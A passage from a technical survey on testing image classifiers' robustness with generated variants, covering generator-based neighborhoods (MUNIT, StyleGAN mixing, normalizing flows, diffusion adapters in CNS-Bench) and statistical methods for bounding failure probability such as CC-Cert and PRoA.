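Paired images can be hard to collect. For snow, someone would have to photograph the same traffic sign from the same position with and without snow. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, need only two unpaired collections, one of images without snow and one of images with it. They train a "model of natural variation" G(x, δ), where δ plays the same role as the latent code z. If x comes from the snow-free collection and δ from a simple distribution, G's outputs should follow the same distribution as the snowy collection.

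Robey and colleagues train the model G with MUNIT, an image-translation system built from VAE-like autoencoders and GANs. MUNIT separates an image into one code for its content, such as the sign, and another for its conditions, such as the weather. The tester keeps the content code and draws a new condition code δ, with each coordinate between −1 and 1. They found that two dimensions were enough for δ on small images and used eight for larger ones.

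Matching two collections of images is a weaker requirement than matching pairs. A generator could meet the weaker requirement while turning every clear stop sign into a snowy speed-limit sign, as long as its output had the same overall mix of signs as the snowy collection. MUNIT separates content from conditions, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. If the snowy collection has a larger share of speed-limit signs than the clear one, the generator must change some signs to match it exactly.

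Classifiers trained on G's output provide evidence that G learns something useful. Robey and colleagues used a traffic-sign dataset with difficulty levels from 0 to 5. They trained G on unlabeled images from levels 0 and 2, then trained a classifier on labeled level-0 images and difficult variants that G made from them. At level 5, this classifier scored 70.7% in snow and 70.1% in haze. A classifier trained directly on labeled images from levels 0 and 2 scored 60.9% and 47.5%. In another test, they trained G on ten ImageNet classes and used it to train a classifier for fifty other classes. On ImageNet-C, accuracy rose from 26.9% to 53.0% under brightness corruption and from 20.9% to 31.1% under snow.

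So G can apply a condition to objects that weren't in its training data. These tests don't show how often a random δ gives light snow or a blizzard, and a PR score would also depend on that frequency. Robey and colleagues tested how much the quality of G matters by training classifiers with copies of G saved at different points in its training. Later copies made the classifiers more robust. The copy saved after ten steps produced only noise and gave almost no benefit. They add that a learned model isn't guaranteed to reflect natural conditions.

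### Mixing the codes of two portraits

Some GANs separate content from conditions without being trained on two collections. StyleGAN feeds its code into the generator at several resolutions. The parts used at coarse resolutions mainly control features such as pose, while those used at fine resolutions mainly control the color scheme. *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* (Gowal, Qin et al., 2019) keeps a portrait's coarse code and replaces its fine code with that of another portrait chosen at random. The resulting neighborhood is not limited to a small radius, because almost any fine style can be combined with any face.

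StyleGAN has no encoder, so Gowal and colleagues search for each photograph's code. They start from an average code, generate an image, and compare it with the photograph, both in pixel values and in the activations of a separate image network. They then adjust the code to reduce the difference, and repeat. Several codes can produce the same image, and some of them mix badly with other styles, so the search also penalizes codes whose image changes too much when the fine part is replaced.

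Training on random mixtures raised the accuracy of smile detection in celebrity portraits only from 90.2% to 90.4%, while training on the mixtures most likely to cause errors raised it to 92.3%.

A test with colored digits suggests why random mixing can have so little effect. Gowal and colleagues trained StyleGAN on red, green and blue digits, varying the share of red ones. They trained a simple classifier on the mixtures and tested it on digits with evenly distributed colors.

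| StyleGAN's training data | Random mixing | Worst-case mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced colors | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| 99% red | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| 99.9% red | 53.6% | 85.0% |

A generator trained almost entirely on red digits rarely produces a green one, so the classifier saw few in training. The same imbalance would distort a PR score, since a classifier that failed on every green digit could still score above 99% on samples from this generator. The generator reproduces the proportions of its training data, so drawing codes from a standard normal distribution does not make the test neutral.

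Gowal and colleagues also assume that the fine code has no effect on the correct label. This is plausible for a smile detector, but it would fail for a hair color classifier. The assumption could fail even for a smile detector if the factors are *entangled*, meaning that one part of the code controls several things. For example, a change meant to alter the lighting might also alter the mouth.

### Exact inversion and reconstruction error

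A generator's reconstruction of a photograph from its latent code usually differs slightly from the photograph. This difference can lower a robustness score before any variation is added. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of photographs, 90% of their reconstructions and 88% of generated variants. Five points of the seven-point drop then come from reconstruction. A tester can show this effect by also reporting accuracy on the reconstructions.

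A conditional generator can have a similar problem, because it may never have learned to return the original image. Wong and Kolter trained their main CIFAR-10 generator to produce only corrupted images, so its set may not include the clean photograph. When they included clean images among the outputs, the radius grew from 28 to 34, and the error for a well-chosen code also rose.

Yüksel, Stich and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization*, avoid reconstruction error with a normalizing flow, a generative model in which every step can be reversed. A typical step splits the list of numbers into two parts, a and b, leaves a unchanged and replaces b with

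b' = b · exp(s(a)) + t(a),

where s and t are neural networks. Since a is still available, the step can be undone exactly:

b = (b' − t(a)) · exp(−s(a)).

Many such steps, with the numbers rearranged between them, turn an image x into a code F(x). Reversing the steps turns the code back into x, apart from rounding error. The drawback is that the code must be as long as the image, which is 3,072 numbers for CIFAR-10.

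The random version of the test adds clipped normal noise to the code F(x) and decodes the result. The adversarial version searches for the most damaging change of at most a fixed length to the code. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for classifiers trained in four ways.

| Training | Random latent noise | Adversarial latent change |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.5% | 58.8% |
| Against pixel attacks | 76.9% | 36.2% |
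| On random latent noise | 94.1% | 71.2% |
| On adversarial latent changes | 94.6% | 76.4% |

Training against pixel attacks made the classifier more fragile in this neighborhood, even after accounting for its lower accuracy on unchanged images. Robustness in a pixel norm ball therefore did not carry over there. Engstrom and colleagues found something similar for rotations and shifts.

The method also helps when labeled images are scarce. With 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set, a classifier with ordinary augmentation reached 64.1% accuracy. Random latent noise raised this to 70.1%, and adversarial changes raised it to 80.4%. An earlier method used a combined VAE and GAN, which can only approximately invert images, and reached 58.9%. Yüksel and colleagues suspect that exact inversion explains the difference. But they ran the older method with default settings intended for another dataset, and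 the two models differ in many other ways. They leave separating these effects to future work.

Another way to avoid inversion is to start from generated images, whose codes are already known. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, do this with birds from StyleGAN and everyday objects from BigGAN, another GAN. They compare ordinary classifiers with ones that first predict attributes that people can recognize. A generated bird has no verified species, so they keep only images on which both classifiers agree and use the shared prediction as the label. If both classifiers make the same mistake, it counts as correct. This selection also removes many of the difficult cases, so the remaining images are easier to classify than real photographs.

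### What a latent radius measures

A latent radius of 3.9 has meaning only within one trained generator, unlike a rotation of 30 degrees, which means the same thing in every test. In Wong and Kolter's CIFAR-10 set, the radius mostly determines which corruptions are included. A radius of 5 includes all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression, but excludes frost, fog, snow, elastic distortion and glass blur. All these corruptions had the same nominal severity in the training data, so a larger radius adds new kinds of corruption, not just harsher ones.

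The length of a latent change is also a poor guide to how much the image changes. In Yüksel and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 setting, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 per latent number and is clipped at 0.25, which gives a typical length of about 10 over 3,072 numbers. Their adversarial changes have a maximum length of 1. Yet the noise and the adversarial changes move the image by similar ℓ2 distances in pixel space, 4.2 and 4.6 on average. The adversarial search evidently uses directions in which the generator is much more sensitive.

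Random draws from a latent ball concentrate near its edge, as they do in pixel space. In a 500-dimensional ball of radius 3.9, nearly every draw has a length close to 3.9, but its component along any given direction has a standard deviation of only about 0.17. If fog depends mainly on a few directions, random sampling at this radius will almost never produce much fog, although a search for the worst code could move the full 3.9 along those directions. PR over a latent ball can therefore be high for the same geometric reason as PR over a pixel ball. Using fewer latent dimensions, as Robey and colleagues do, reduces this problem.

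At Wong and Kolter's full radius of 28, a tester can't judge how strong a variant is from the length of its code. Normal draws in 500 dimensions typically have a length of about 22, while three-quarters of the corrupted test images have mean codes within 10.2 of the center. The draws aren't necessarily too harsh, because much of their length may lie in dimensions that barely affect the image.

One remedy is to state the radius as the share of real changes it contains. Wong and Kolter test at radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, which contain 25%, 50% and 75% of the encoded corruptions. Robey and colleagues offer no comparable justification for the size of their cube, which they call "not fundamental".

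Niazi and colleagues get a more interpretable scale without training a generator. Their noise, shaped by the 500 training images nearest to x, is equivalent to

g(z, x) = x + UΛ^½ z,

where the columns of U are the main directions in which those neighbors differ and Λ holds the variance along each. A step of 1 in any latent direction is therefore one standard deviation of the variation among the neighbors, and z = 0 returns the photograph exactly. The limitation is that every path is a straight line in pixel space. Moving partway from one head position to another in this way can produce something like a double exposure, where a good generator would turn the head.

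### Labels that change along a path

A generator trained on several classes can usually move smoothly from one to another. Moving from the code for a 4 to the code for a 9 produces digits that could be either, then digits that are clearly 9s. If the test keeps the label 4 throughout, it counts a correct answer of 9 as a failure. A conditional generator trained on pairs of images of the same object is less likely to cause this problem, but codes far from those used in training can still produce faulty images. For lighting, the worst cases at Wong and Kolter's full radius included dark shadows that hid parts of the scene.

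*ELVAE* (2026) estimates how often perturbing a handwritten digit with a VAE changes its class, as judged by a separate classifier that is 98.8% accurate on real digits. The class changed in 4.4% of perturbations for the fifth of starting digits with the lowest uncertainty on one of the model's measures, and in 7.5% for the fifth with the highest. The classifier may have misread some unusual-looking digits, so these rates are not exact counts of out-of-class samples. But they are large enough to matter when the classifier under test has a failure rate of only a few percent. The difference between the two groups also suggests that the same radius may be safe for some images and too large for others.

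The problem is harder for fine-grained classes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues' generated birds belong to 200 species, which may differ only in details such as wing color. One of their tests switches up to five of fifteen attributes at random and counts every changed prediction as a sign of fragility, but a bird with five different attributes may belong to another species. Small latent moves carry a similar but smaller risk. In their tests, predictions for birds changed more often as the perturbations grew, while predictions for the ten classes of everyday objects hardly changed. Either the bird classifiers were more fragile or the birds had changed species, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations without independent labels for the generated images.

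## Can diffusion models vary one condition by degrees without changing the label?

A text-to-image diffusion model generates an image from a written prompt, so a tester can request a picture of a fox in snow. During training, developers add random noise to captioned images, and a neural network learns to predict that noise from the noisy image, the noise level and the caption. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes part of the predicted noise at each step, often for 50 or 100 steps. Stable Diffusion, a widely used example, works on a compressed version of the image and decodes it at the end. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise. With a deterministic sampler, the same seed and prompt give the same image.

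The simplest robustness test uses one seed with two prompts, such as "a picture of a fox" and "a picture of a fox in snow". This produces one image without snow and one with it, but the tester can't control how much snow there is. The rest of the scene often changes too, because the prompt affects every denoising step, including the early ones that settle the layout. Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023) note in *LANCE* that changing a single word can change the whole image dramatically. If the second fox faces away from the camera, a classifier may fail because of the pose rather than the snow.

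Plain prompts can also introduce unintended differences. *Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) generated images of plates in the grass and found that an ImageNet classifier recognized only 2% of them. Plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, while Stable Diffusion's plates were almost all empty. With plates that resembled ImageNet's, accuracy was 90% without grass and 75% with it. Accuracy on empty plates was 6%, so the missing food explains most of the original failure.

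### A slider for each class and shift

In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) increase one condition in steps while trying to keep the class and layout fixed. They first use *textual inversion*, which Vendrow and colleagues used to generate more typical plates. A diffusion model represents each word of a prompt as a list of numbers. Textual inversion leaves the model unchanged and searches for a new list, used as a new "word", that minimizes the model's noise prediction error on ImageNet's photographs of a class. Replacing class names with these words raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on generated images from 68% to 74%. It also lowered the FID between the generated images and ImageNet, a standard measure of the distance between two image collections, from 33.8 to 27.1, so a gap remains.

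Next, they train a low-rank adapter (LoRA) for each pair of class and shift, such as "fox" and "heavy snow". An adapter is a compact set of changes to the diffusion model's weights. For example, a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix has a million entries, but a rank-4 change to it is the product of a 1,000 × 4 matrix and a 4 × 1,000 matrix, which have 8,000 entries in total. The weights used to generate an image are

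θ* = θ + s · θ_LoRA,

where θ stands for the original weights and s, the scale, is the severity. Training aims for

p_θ*(X | c) ∝ p_θ(X | c) · p_θ(X | c₊)^η,

where X is an image, c the prompt for the class, c₊ the prompt for the class in the shift, and η a fixed weight. The adapted model therefore favors images of a fox that are also likely under the prompt for a fox in snow.

The adapter is active only in the last 75% of the noise steps, when the layout is mostly settled, so it mainly changes the appearance. The benchmark uses scales of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, so each seed gives a path of six images. This path is a neighborhood of a generated image rather than a photograph, and it has one dimension, whereas a latent ball may have hundreds.

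Dünkel and colleagues also tried gradually moving the prompt's numerical encoding from "fox" toward "fox in snow". This takes less computation than training the 1,400 adapters, which took about 2,000 GPU hours in total. The method worked for some classes, but for others it gave unrealistic images or a shift that did not grow steadily.

### Visible snow and a recognizable fox

A larger s usually makes the condition stronger. Dünkel and colleagues measured the strength with CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text, and the score rose in 73% of the half-unit steps in s. They also asked people whether they could clearly identify the shift, and separately checked whether images under snow and cartoon style still showed their class. For the class check, they started with 2,966 sequences whose first image was a good example of its class. They accepted the images that classifiers recognized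 easily, and two annotators looked at each of the roughly 2,700 other images.

| Scale | Class still clear | Shift clearly visible |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 98% | 24% |
| 1.5 | 92% | 49% |
| 2.0 | 84% | 76% |
| 2.5 | 71% | 84% |

The columns come from different samples of images, but together they show the main difficulty, which is making the shift recognizable without obscuring the class. At scale 1, the label nearly always still fits, but most viewers can't identify the shift. At scale 2.5, the shift is usually obvious, but 29% of the images no longer clearly show their class. Each class also has its own adapter, so scale 2 may mean light snow for a fox and a snowdrift for a bucket.

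### The filter becomes part of the neighborhood

To remove out-of-class samples automatically, Dünkel and colleagues combine four scores. One measures how well the image matches the text "a picture of a fox", and another measures how well it matches the same phrase with the shift added. The other two compare the image with its version at scale 0, one using CLIP features and the other using DINOv2 features. The filter removes an image if at least two of the four scores are too low. It caught 88% of the out-of-class samples and wrongly removed 12% of the valid images. A filter using only CLIP's match between image and text caught 90% but wrongly removed 36%.

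Those errors can change the result greatly. Suppose 900 of 1,000 generated images show their class, and a classifier gets 200 of these wrong, along with all 100 out-of-class samples. Its failure rate is 30% without a filter and 22% with a perfect one. If the classifier gets half the valid images that each filter removes wrong, the measured rate is 20% with the four-score filter and 8% with the CLIP filter. Dünkel and colleagues found the same order with a ResNet-50, whose accuracy fell most on unfiltered images and least on CLIP-filtered ones. The curve for their own filter stayed close to the curve for images that people had checked.

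The benchmark's score is therefore a conditional probability:

PR = P[f(x') = y | the filter accepts x'].

Two testers with the same generator and scales but different filters are measuring PR over different neighborhoods.

Dünkel and colleagues generated 420,000 images and kept 192,168 after filtering, using only seeds for which all six images passed. One bad image at scale 2.5 therefore also removes the five milder images from the same seed. Using the same seeds at every scale makes the comparison between scales fair, but the filter favors easy images even at scale 0. A ResNet-50 classifies 91% of the benchmark's scale-0 images correctly, compared with 74% of unfiltered images in the earlier test, though some of that difference may come from the choice of classes.

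The test of the filter has two weaknesses. Dünkel and colleagues apparently set its thresholds on the same labeled images they used to evaluate it, and those images cover only two of the 14 shifts. In a separate, more reassuring check of the finished benchmark, people examined 300 random images and found three out of class, which puts the true share between about 0.2% and 3%. That share is small compared with average failure rates of 10% to 20%.

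The benchmark also ranks CLIP and DINOv2, the models its filter relies on. Models from these two families have the ten lowest relative errors in the study. They may really be more robust, since their developers trained them on far more images than most of the others. But the filter removes images that CLIP and DINOv2 features place far from the class, so it probably removes some valid images on which these models would have failed. Dünkel and colleagues kept models trained on ImageNet out of the filter to avoid this kind of bias. A filter based on a third model, or on people, would show how much of the advantage remains.

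### Failure points and the ranking of classifiers

For one seed, Dünkel and colleagues define the *failure point* as the smallest scale at which the classifier gives the wrong label:

s_fail = min{s : f(X(s)) ≠ c},

where X(s) is the image at scale s and c now stands for the correct class. In practice this is the first of the six tested scales with an error, so the true failure point may lie slightly below it.

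Failure points differ from the *accuracy-severity curve*, which gives accuracy at each severity. The curve alone does not show whether a classifier failed on a seed at scale 1.5 and recovered at scale 2. If a seed's failure point is above s, the classifier is correct at every tested scale up to s, so the share of such seeds is adversarial robustness along the path, to the extent that six scales can measure it. The average height of the curve is PR with all six scales equally likely.

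The study covers more than 40 classifiers, 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts. Eight shifts are styles (cartoon, plush toy, pencil sketch, painting, sculpture, graffiti, video game and tattoo), and the other six are snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm. The main metric is Hendrycks and Dietterich's relative score, computed here as the increase in a classifier's error from scale 0 divided by the same increase for AlexNet. AlexNet therefore scores 1, and lower scores are better. The five networks in the table have different architectures but similar training data and comparable numbers of parameters.

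| Network | Accuracy at scale 0 | Accuracy at scale 2.5 | Average accuracy | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba | 91% | 80% | 88% | 0.574 |
| DeiT3 | 91% | 79% | 87% | 0.610 |
| ConvNeXt | 93% | 79% | 89% | 0.686 |
| ResNet-152 | 89% | 73% | 84% | 0.790 |
| ViT | 87% | 69% | 81% | 0.926 |

Dünkel and colleagues conclude from the relative errors that visual state-space models, such as VMamba, are more robust than transformers (DeiT3 and ViT) and convolutional networks (ConvNeXt and ResNet). This is a lot to infer from one state-space model with a small lead. The conclusion also depends on the score, because ConvNeXt ranks first by average accuracy, and therefore by PR. It loses slightly more accuracy than VMamba as the shift grows, but starts from a higher level.

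The pretraining results are also close. Pretraining on unlabeled images seems to help. The relative error is 0.669 for MoCo v3 and 0.732 for MAE, compared with 0.926 for ordinary supervised training on the same data. The paper reports DINOv1 as the best of these methods at 0.636, but its supplement gives 0.676 for the same model, which would put it behind MoCo v3.

The ranking of architectures changes with severity for some shifts. ViT does better than the others at low scales of painting style and worse at high ones, while the order stays the same at all scales of cartoon style. Failures build up gradually under snow, but many classifiers suddenly start to fail on cartoon images at about scale 1.5. One possible reason is that ImageNet has a "comic book" class, and a cartoon fox may look like a page from a comic book. If so, the label becomes ambiguous even though the image still shows a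 fox.

### Comparison with photographs of real weather

OOD-CV is a dataset of photographs of ten kinds of object, with a test set that includes unusual weather. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on its training photographs, then tested it on 500 photographs of unusual weather and on generated images of the same kinds of object. On generated snow, rain and fog, accuracy stayed near 95% up to scale 1.5 and began to fall at scale 2, with the largest drop for fog. Even at scale 3, accuracy was still higher than on the real photographs of unusual weather.

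| Weather in photograph | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 273 | 70.3% |
| Rain | 74 | 66.2% |
| Fog | 24 | 62.5% |
| Unknown | 129 | 66.7% |

Dünkel and colleagues suggest that the photographs are harder for reasons other than weather. Some objects are partly hidden or out of the frame, and image size and quality vary. The last row of the table, which covers photographs in which CLIP could not confidently identify snow, rain or fog, gives this explanation some support. The classifier did about as badly on those photographs as on the others.

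But the same gap would appear if the generated weather were too mild or the generated objects were easier to recognize. Separating these explanations would require photographs of similar quality and framing with and without bad weather, which the comparison lacks. The fog result is also very uncertain, since with 15 correct answers out of 24, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 41% to 81%. CLIP also assigned the weather labels, although Dünkel and colleagues looked through them and found that they agreed with human judgment.

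There is better evidence that the style shifts resemble real ones. Training a ResNet-50 further on an equal mix of ImageNet photographs and benchmark images raised its accuracy on ImageNet-R, a collection of artworks and other renditions, from 27.3% to 37.6%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by two percentage points. This suggests that the generated styles share useful features with real renditions, but it gives little indication of whether scale 2 is a common or a rare amount of any condition.

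*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro et al., 2026) comes closer to the comparison that OOD-CV lacks. The study used a variational autoencoder to make chest X-rays look as if they came from another scanner, then compared the resulting change in performance with the change on real images from that scanner, matched by age group and diagnosis. The two changes had a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.30 for sharpening, the best ordinary perturbation. However, performance fell when switching from one scanner to the other and rose when switching back. The rank correlation was only 0.49, about what a test would get if it distinguished the two directions but ordered the classifiers at random within each. The results are therefore good evidence that the generated images capture the scanner change, but weaker evidence that they can be used to pick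 the best classifier for it.

Dünkel and colleagues concede two limits of their benchmark. The generator learns associations from its training data, so an adapter for snow may also change things that often appear with snow. A classifier's failure therefore isn't always due to the condition in the prompt. Generated images may also differ from photographs in ways that affect classifiers even at scale 0.

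### Benchmarks that edit photographs or keep the hardest images

Prabhu and colleagues start from photographs, which makes the second of these limits easier to check. Their system captions a photograph, uses a language model to change one element of the caption, such as the background, and edits the photograph to match. Before editing, it runs the diffusion process backwards to find noise from which the diffusion model can rebuild the photograph. Diffusion editors can alter an image even when instructed to change nothing. *NoOp-Bench* measures this effect across four model architectures. But when Prabhu and colleagues reconstructed their photographs without any edit, the accuracy of the four classifiers they tested changed by less than half a point.

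Accuracy fell by 4 to 8 points on the edited images. In a small human study, the original label remained plausible for 95% of them. If the classifiers failed on all of the other 5%, incorrect labels would account for ConvNeXt's entire drop and about a third of CLIP's. Each edit is also either applied or not, so the results don't show how accuracy changes with severity.

Other benchmarks keep only images that are difficult for classifiers. *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) combined 113 kinds of object with 547 backgrounds, textures and materials. CLIP recognized 94% to 96% of the images in the full pool, compared with 75% on ImageNet. The benchmark kept only images that four chosen models all misclassified, and people checked the labels. Another version of CLIP scored 21.9% on the remaining 4,835 images. This score doesn't measure PR, because the images were selected for difficulty.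 Estimating the chance of failure on a random object and background requires the full pool, where CLIP failed on about 5% of images.

*Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026) selects hard images in several rounds. A language model adds something to the caption, such as a hot-air balloon, and a diffusion model generates the image. An object detector checks that the labeled object is still there. The system then keeps the image on which a ResNet-50 has the highest loss and adds another element to its caption. Average accuracy for four classifiers was 77% after one round, 49.5% after two and 24% after three. Plain generated images lowered accuracy by at most about one point, so the drop isn't just because the images are synthetic.

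The number of rounds is a kind of severity, but it does not measure degrees of one condition because each round adds a different object or setting. Out-of-class samples are also a bigger problem than in CNS-Bench. People checked 699 generated images and found 79 that the detector would have accepted even though the labeled object was missing, about 16% of all those it accepted. A classifier that correctly detects no dragonfly in an image labeled "dragonfly" has a high loss on that image. Choosing the image with the highest loss may therefore favor mislabeled images, which may explain some of the fall to 24%.

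## How is failure probability estimated and bounded over these neighborhoods?

A tester can estimate a classifier's failure probability at an image, F = 1 − PR(x), by drawing random variants and counting errors. But a classifier that makes no errors in a thousand draws may still fail once in ten thousand, so anyone deciding whether to use it also needs an upper limit on F. With enough draws, a tester can state a limit that holds with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. For neighborhoods that come from a generator, a tester can sometimes calculate limits that hold with certainty along a path of images. Smoothing methods use random draws to guarantee that a modified classifier gives the same answer throughout a region.

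### Limits from plain sampling

Suppose a classifier makes no errors on n independent draws. With failure probability F, this happens with probability (1 − F)^n. The 95% upper limit is the F that makes this probability 5%:

F = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 draws without an error, the limit is about 0.1%. The Clopper–Pearson interval extends the same calculation to any number of errors.

Hoeffding's inequality is a simpler and looser tool. If m of n draws fail, then

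P(|m/n − F| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side of Hoeffding's inequality to 0.05 shows that estimating the failure probability F to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes n = ln(40) / (2 × 0.01²), or about 18,450 draws. The inequality holds for every F, including 0.5, where the failure count varies most, so it requires more draws than necessary when failures are rare. After 3,000 draws without a failure, its one-sided version only bounds F at 2.2% with 95% confidence.

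The number of draws needed also depends on whether the claim is about an average or about single images. To estimate average PR over a large collection, a tester can use a new image for each of 18,450 draws in total. Bounding F at 0.1% for each of 500 images takes 3,000 draws per image, or 1.5 million runs of the network. Even then, up to 25 of the 500 bounds could be wrong on average. For all 500 to hold at once with 95% confidence, the tester needs about 9,200 draws per image.

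### When failures are rare

Showing that the failure probability F is at most one in a million takes three million draws with no errors. Measuring an F of that size to within about 10% takes around 100 errors, and therefore around 100 million draws.

Webb and colleagues use adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into several common ones. Their function s(x) is zero or more when the network fails, so values slightly below zero are near misses. With rising levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K < 0,

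F = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_K).

A tester might draw 1,000 variants, set L₁ so that 100 of them exceed it, and discard the rest. The method then copies the survivors and moves the copies by small random steps, rejecting any step that would take a copy below L₁. The new set of 1,000 determines L₂, and the process repeats. If a tenth of the variants survive each round, six rounds reach a probability of one in a million.

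The estimate has no guaranteed error bound, and it depends on near misses leading to failures. For example, if few near misses surround a narrow range of failing angles, the moving copies may never find that range.

Importance sampling draws more often from conditions where failures are likely and then corrects for this. If the variants come from a distribution q(t) in place of the intended p(t), then

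F ≈ (1/n) Σ p(tᵢ)/q(tᵢ), summed over the draws that fail.

Suppose dense fog makes up one in 10,000 draws under p and half of all draws under the tester's distribution, q. Each failure in dense fog then counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. Sampling from q saves much computation if the tester guessed correctly where failures occur. If failures also occur in a condition that is very rare under q, most runs will miss them, and a run that finds one will give it a very large weight.

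### How CC-Cert uses changes in confidence

*CC-Cert* (Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues, 2021) records how far the classifier's confidence moves on each draw, which gives more information than plain counting, which records only whether the label changed.

Let Z be the largest change in the probability that the classifier gives to any class, and let d be half the gap between its top two classes on the original image. If Z is less than d, the label cannot change, because the top class loses less than d and every rival gains less than d. For an image that the classifier gets right, F is therefore at most P(Z ≥ d). The Chernoff–Cramér inequality limits this probability for any t > 0:

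P(Z ≥ d) ≤ E[e^(tZ)] / e^(td).

The probability that Z ≥ d is at most the average of e^(tZ)/e^(td), because this ratio is at least 1 whenever Z ≥ d and positive otherwise. If no variant changes any class's score by more than 0.1 and d is 0.4, a large t brings this bound close to zero.

The true average of e^(tZ) is unknown, so the procedure estimates it:

- Apply 200 random transformations to the image and record Z for each.
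- Use their average of e^(tZ) to compute the limit for 500 values of t, and keep the lowest result.
- Do this 30 times with new draws, take the highest of the 30 results, and divide it by 0.9.

The last step guards against a lucky batch. The table gives results for an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with 91.2% accuracy on unchanged images. The certified columns show the share of 500 test images that it classified correctly and with a calculated limit on F below the stated value. The grid column requires correct classification at every point of a grid with 20 values per parameter.

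| Transformation | Correct on whole grid | Certified, F < 10⁻⁴ | Certified, F < 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 10° | 73.4% | 71.0% | 64.6% |
| Brightness up to 40% | 58.4% | 55.2% | 47.8% |
| Contrast up to 40% | 91.6% | 69.6% | 62.4% |
| Shift up to 20% | 40.4% | 35.2% | 28.0% |

The large gap for contrast may come from the condition Z < d, which is stricter than necessary. If the probabilities of three classes move from 0.9, 0.1 and 0 to 0.45, 0.2 and 0.35, the top class has lost more than d = 0.4, but the label is still the same.

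Failure limits of 10⁻¹⁰ from 6,000 draws deserve suspicion, since plain counting could only give 0.05% after 6,000 draws without an error. Pautov and colleagues attribute the improvement to the extra information in Z. But it also depends on an assumption. Their theorem gives the risk that the calculated limit is lower than the inequality allows:

risk < [1 / (1 + 200 × (1 − 0.9)² / C²)]^30,

where C is the standard deviation of e^(tZ) divided by its mean. They assume that C is about 1, which makes the risk about 5 in 10¹⁵. If C is 5, the formula gives only 10%.

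Rare, sudden failures make C large. Suppose one variant in 10,000 fools the classifier completely, and the others barely affect its confidence. There is then a 55% chance that all 6,000 draws miss the failure, in which case the procedure returns a limit of practically zero. A grid of 20 values would usually miss it too, so the agreement with the grid in the table does not rule out such a failure. The theorem also assumes that t is fixed in advance, but the procedure picks the t that gives the lowest result on the sampled data. The smallest limits are therefore believable only if there is separate evidence that confidence changes gradually over the whole range.

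### PRoA decides when to stop

A tester rarely knows in advance how many draws an image will need. An image that fails half the time takes few draws to reject, while one with a failure rate close to the tolerance takes many. Hoeffding's inequality holds for a sample size chosen beforehand, so it does not cover a tester who checks the result after every batch and stops once it looks clear. Repeated checks make a favorable result by chance more likely.

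In *PRoA*, Zhang and colleagues use an adaptive version of the inequality that holds at all sample sizes together. With n draws so far and an allowed risk δ of a wrong verdict, the margin of error is

ε(n) = √{[0.6 ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + ln(24/δ)/1.8] / n}.

At 10,000 draws and δ = 10⁻⁴, this margin is 3.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the ordinary inequality. It is wider because it must remain valid no matter when sampling stops.

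PRoA counts a draw as a possible failure if Z ≥ d, the same condition as in CC-Cert. Let m be the number of such draws and τ the tolerated failure rate, which Zhang and colleagues set at 5%. After each batch, the program takes one of three actions:

- If m/n + ε(n) ≤ τ, it certifies the image.
- If m/n − ε(n) > τ, it rejects the image.
- Otherwise it draws another batch, up to a maximum.

With δ = 10⁻⁴, an image that fails half the time takes about 45 draws to reject, and one that never fails takes about 3,830 to certify. A Clopper–Pearson test with a fixed sample could certify the second image after 180 draws with no failures, but it would reject most images with a true failure rate of 1%, because they usually fail at least once in that many draws.

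In CC-Cert, 10⁻¹⁰ is a limit on how often the classifier fails, while in PRoA it is the risk that the verdict is wrong, and the tolerated failure rate is still 5%. PRoA therefore makes a much weaker claim about the classifier, but it needs no assumption about C.

Zhang and colleagues tested an ordinary ResNet-18 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, here with δ = 10⁻⁴:

| Transformation | Accuracy on random draws | Certified, F < 5% | Correct on whole grid |
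|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 35° | 76.8% | 32.0% | 26.9% |
| Scaling by 70% to 130% | 86.9% | 67.1% | 45.4% |
| Shift up to 30% | 89.6% | 79.4% | 62.8% |
| Brightness and contrast up to 30% | 92.7% | 84.1% | 72.6% |

Under rotation, the network correctly classifies about three-quarters of draws, but the method can certify a failure rate below 5% for less than a third of the images.

On ImageNet, with δ = 10⁻¹⁰, testing a ResNet took an average of 5,820 draws per image for rotation and 2,420 for blur. Blur took fewer because clear failures end the test early, and only 17% of images passed for blur, compared with 54% for rotation. In a CIFAR-10 test of 500 images with at most 10,000 draws each, PRoA certified 434, rejected 52 and reached no verdict on 14. After 10,000 draws, the margin of error is about 4.2 percentage points, so the test cannot reach a verdict on an image with a measured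 failure rate between roughly 0.8% and 9.2%.

### Following a latent path through the network

Sampling treats the classifier as a black box. A tester who knows the weights of both the generator and the classifier can track a whole line of latent codes through them. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev developed a method for this in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020). Mirman, Hägele and colleagues call it GenProve in *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (2021).

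Let e₁ and e₂ be the latent codes of two images, such as a portrait and its mirror image. The codes between them are

e(α) = e₁ + α(e₂ − e₁), with α drawn uniformly from 0 to 1.

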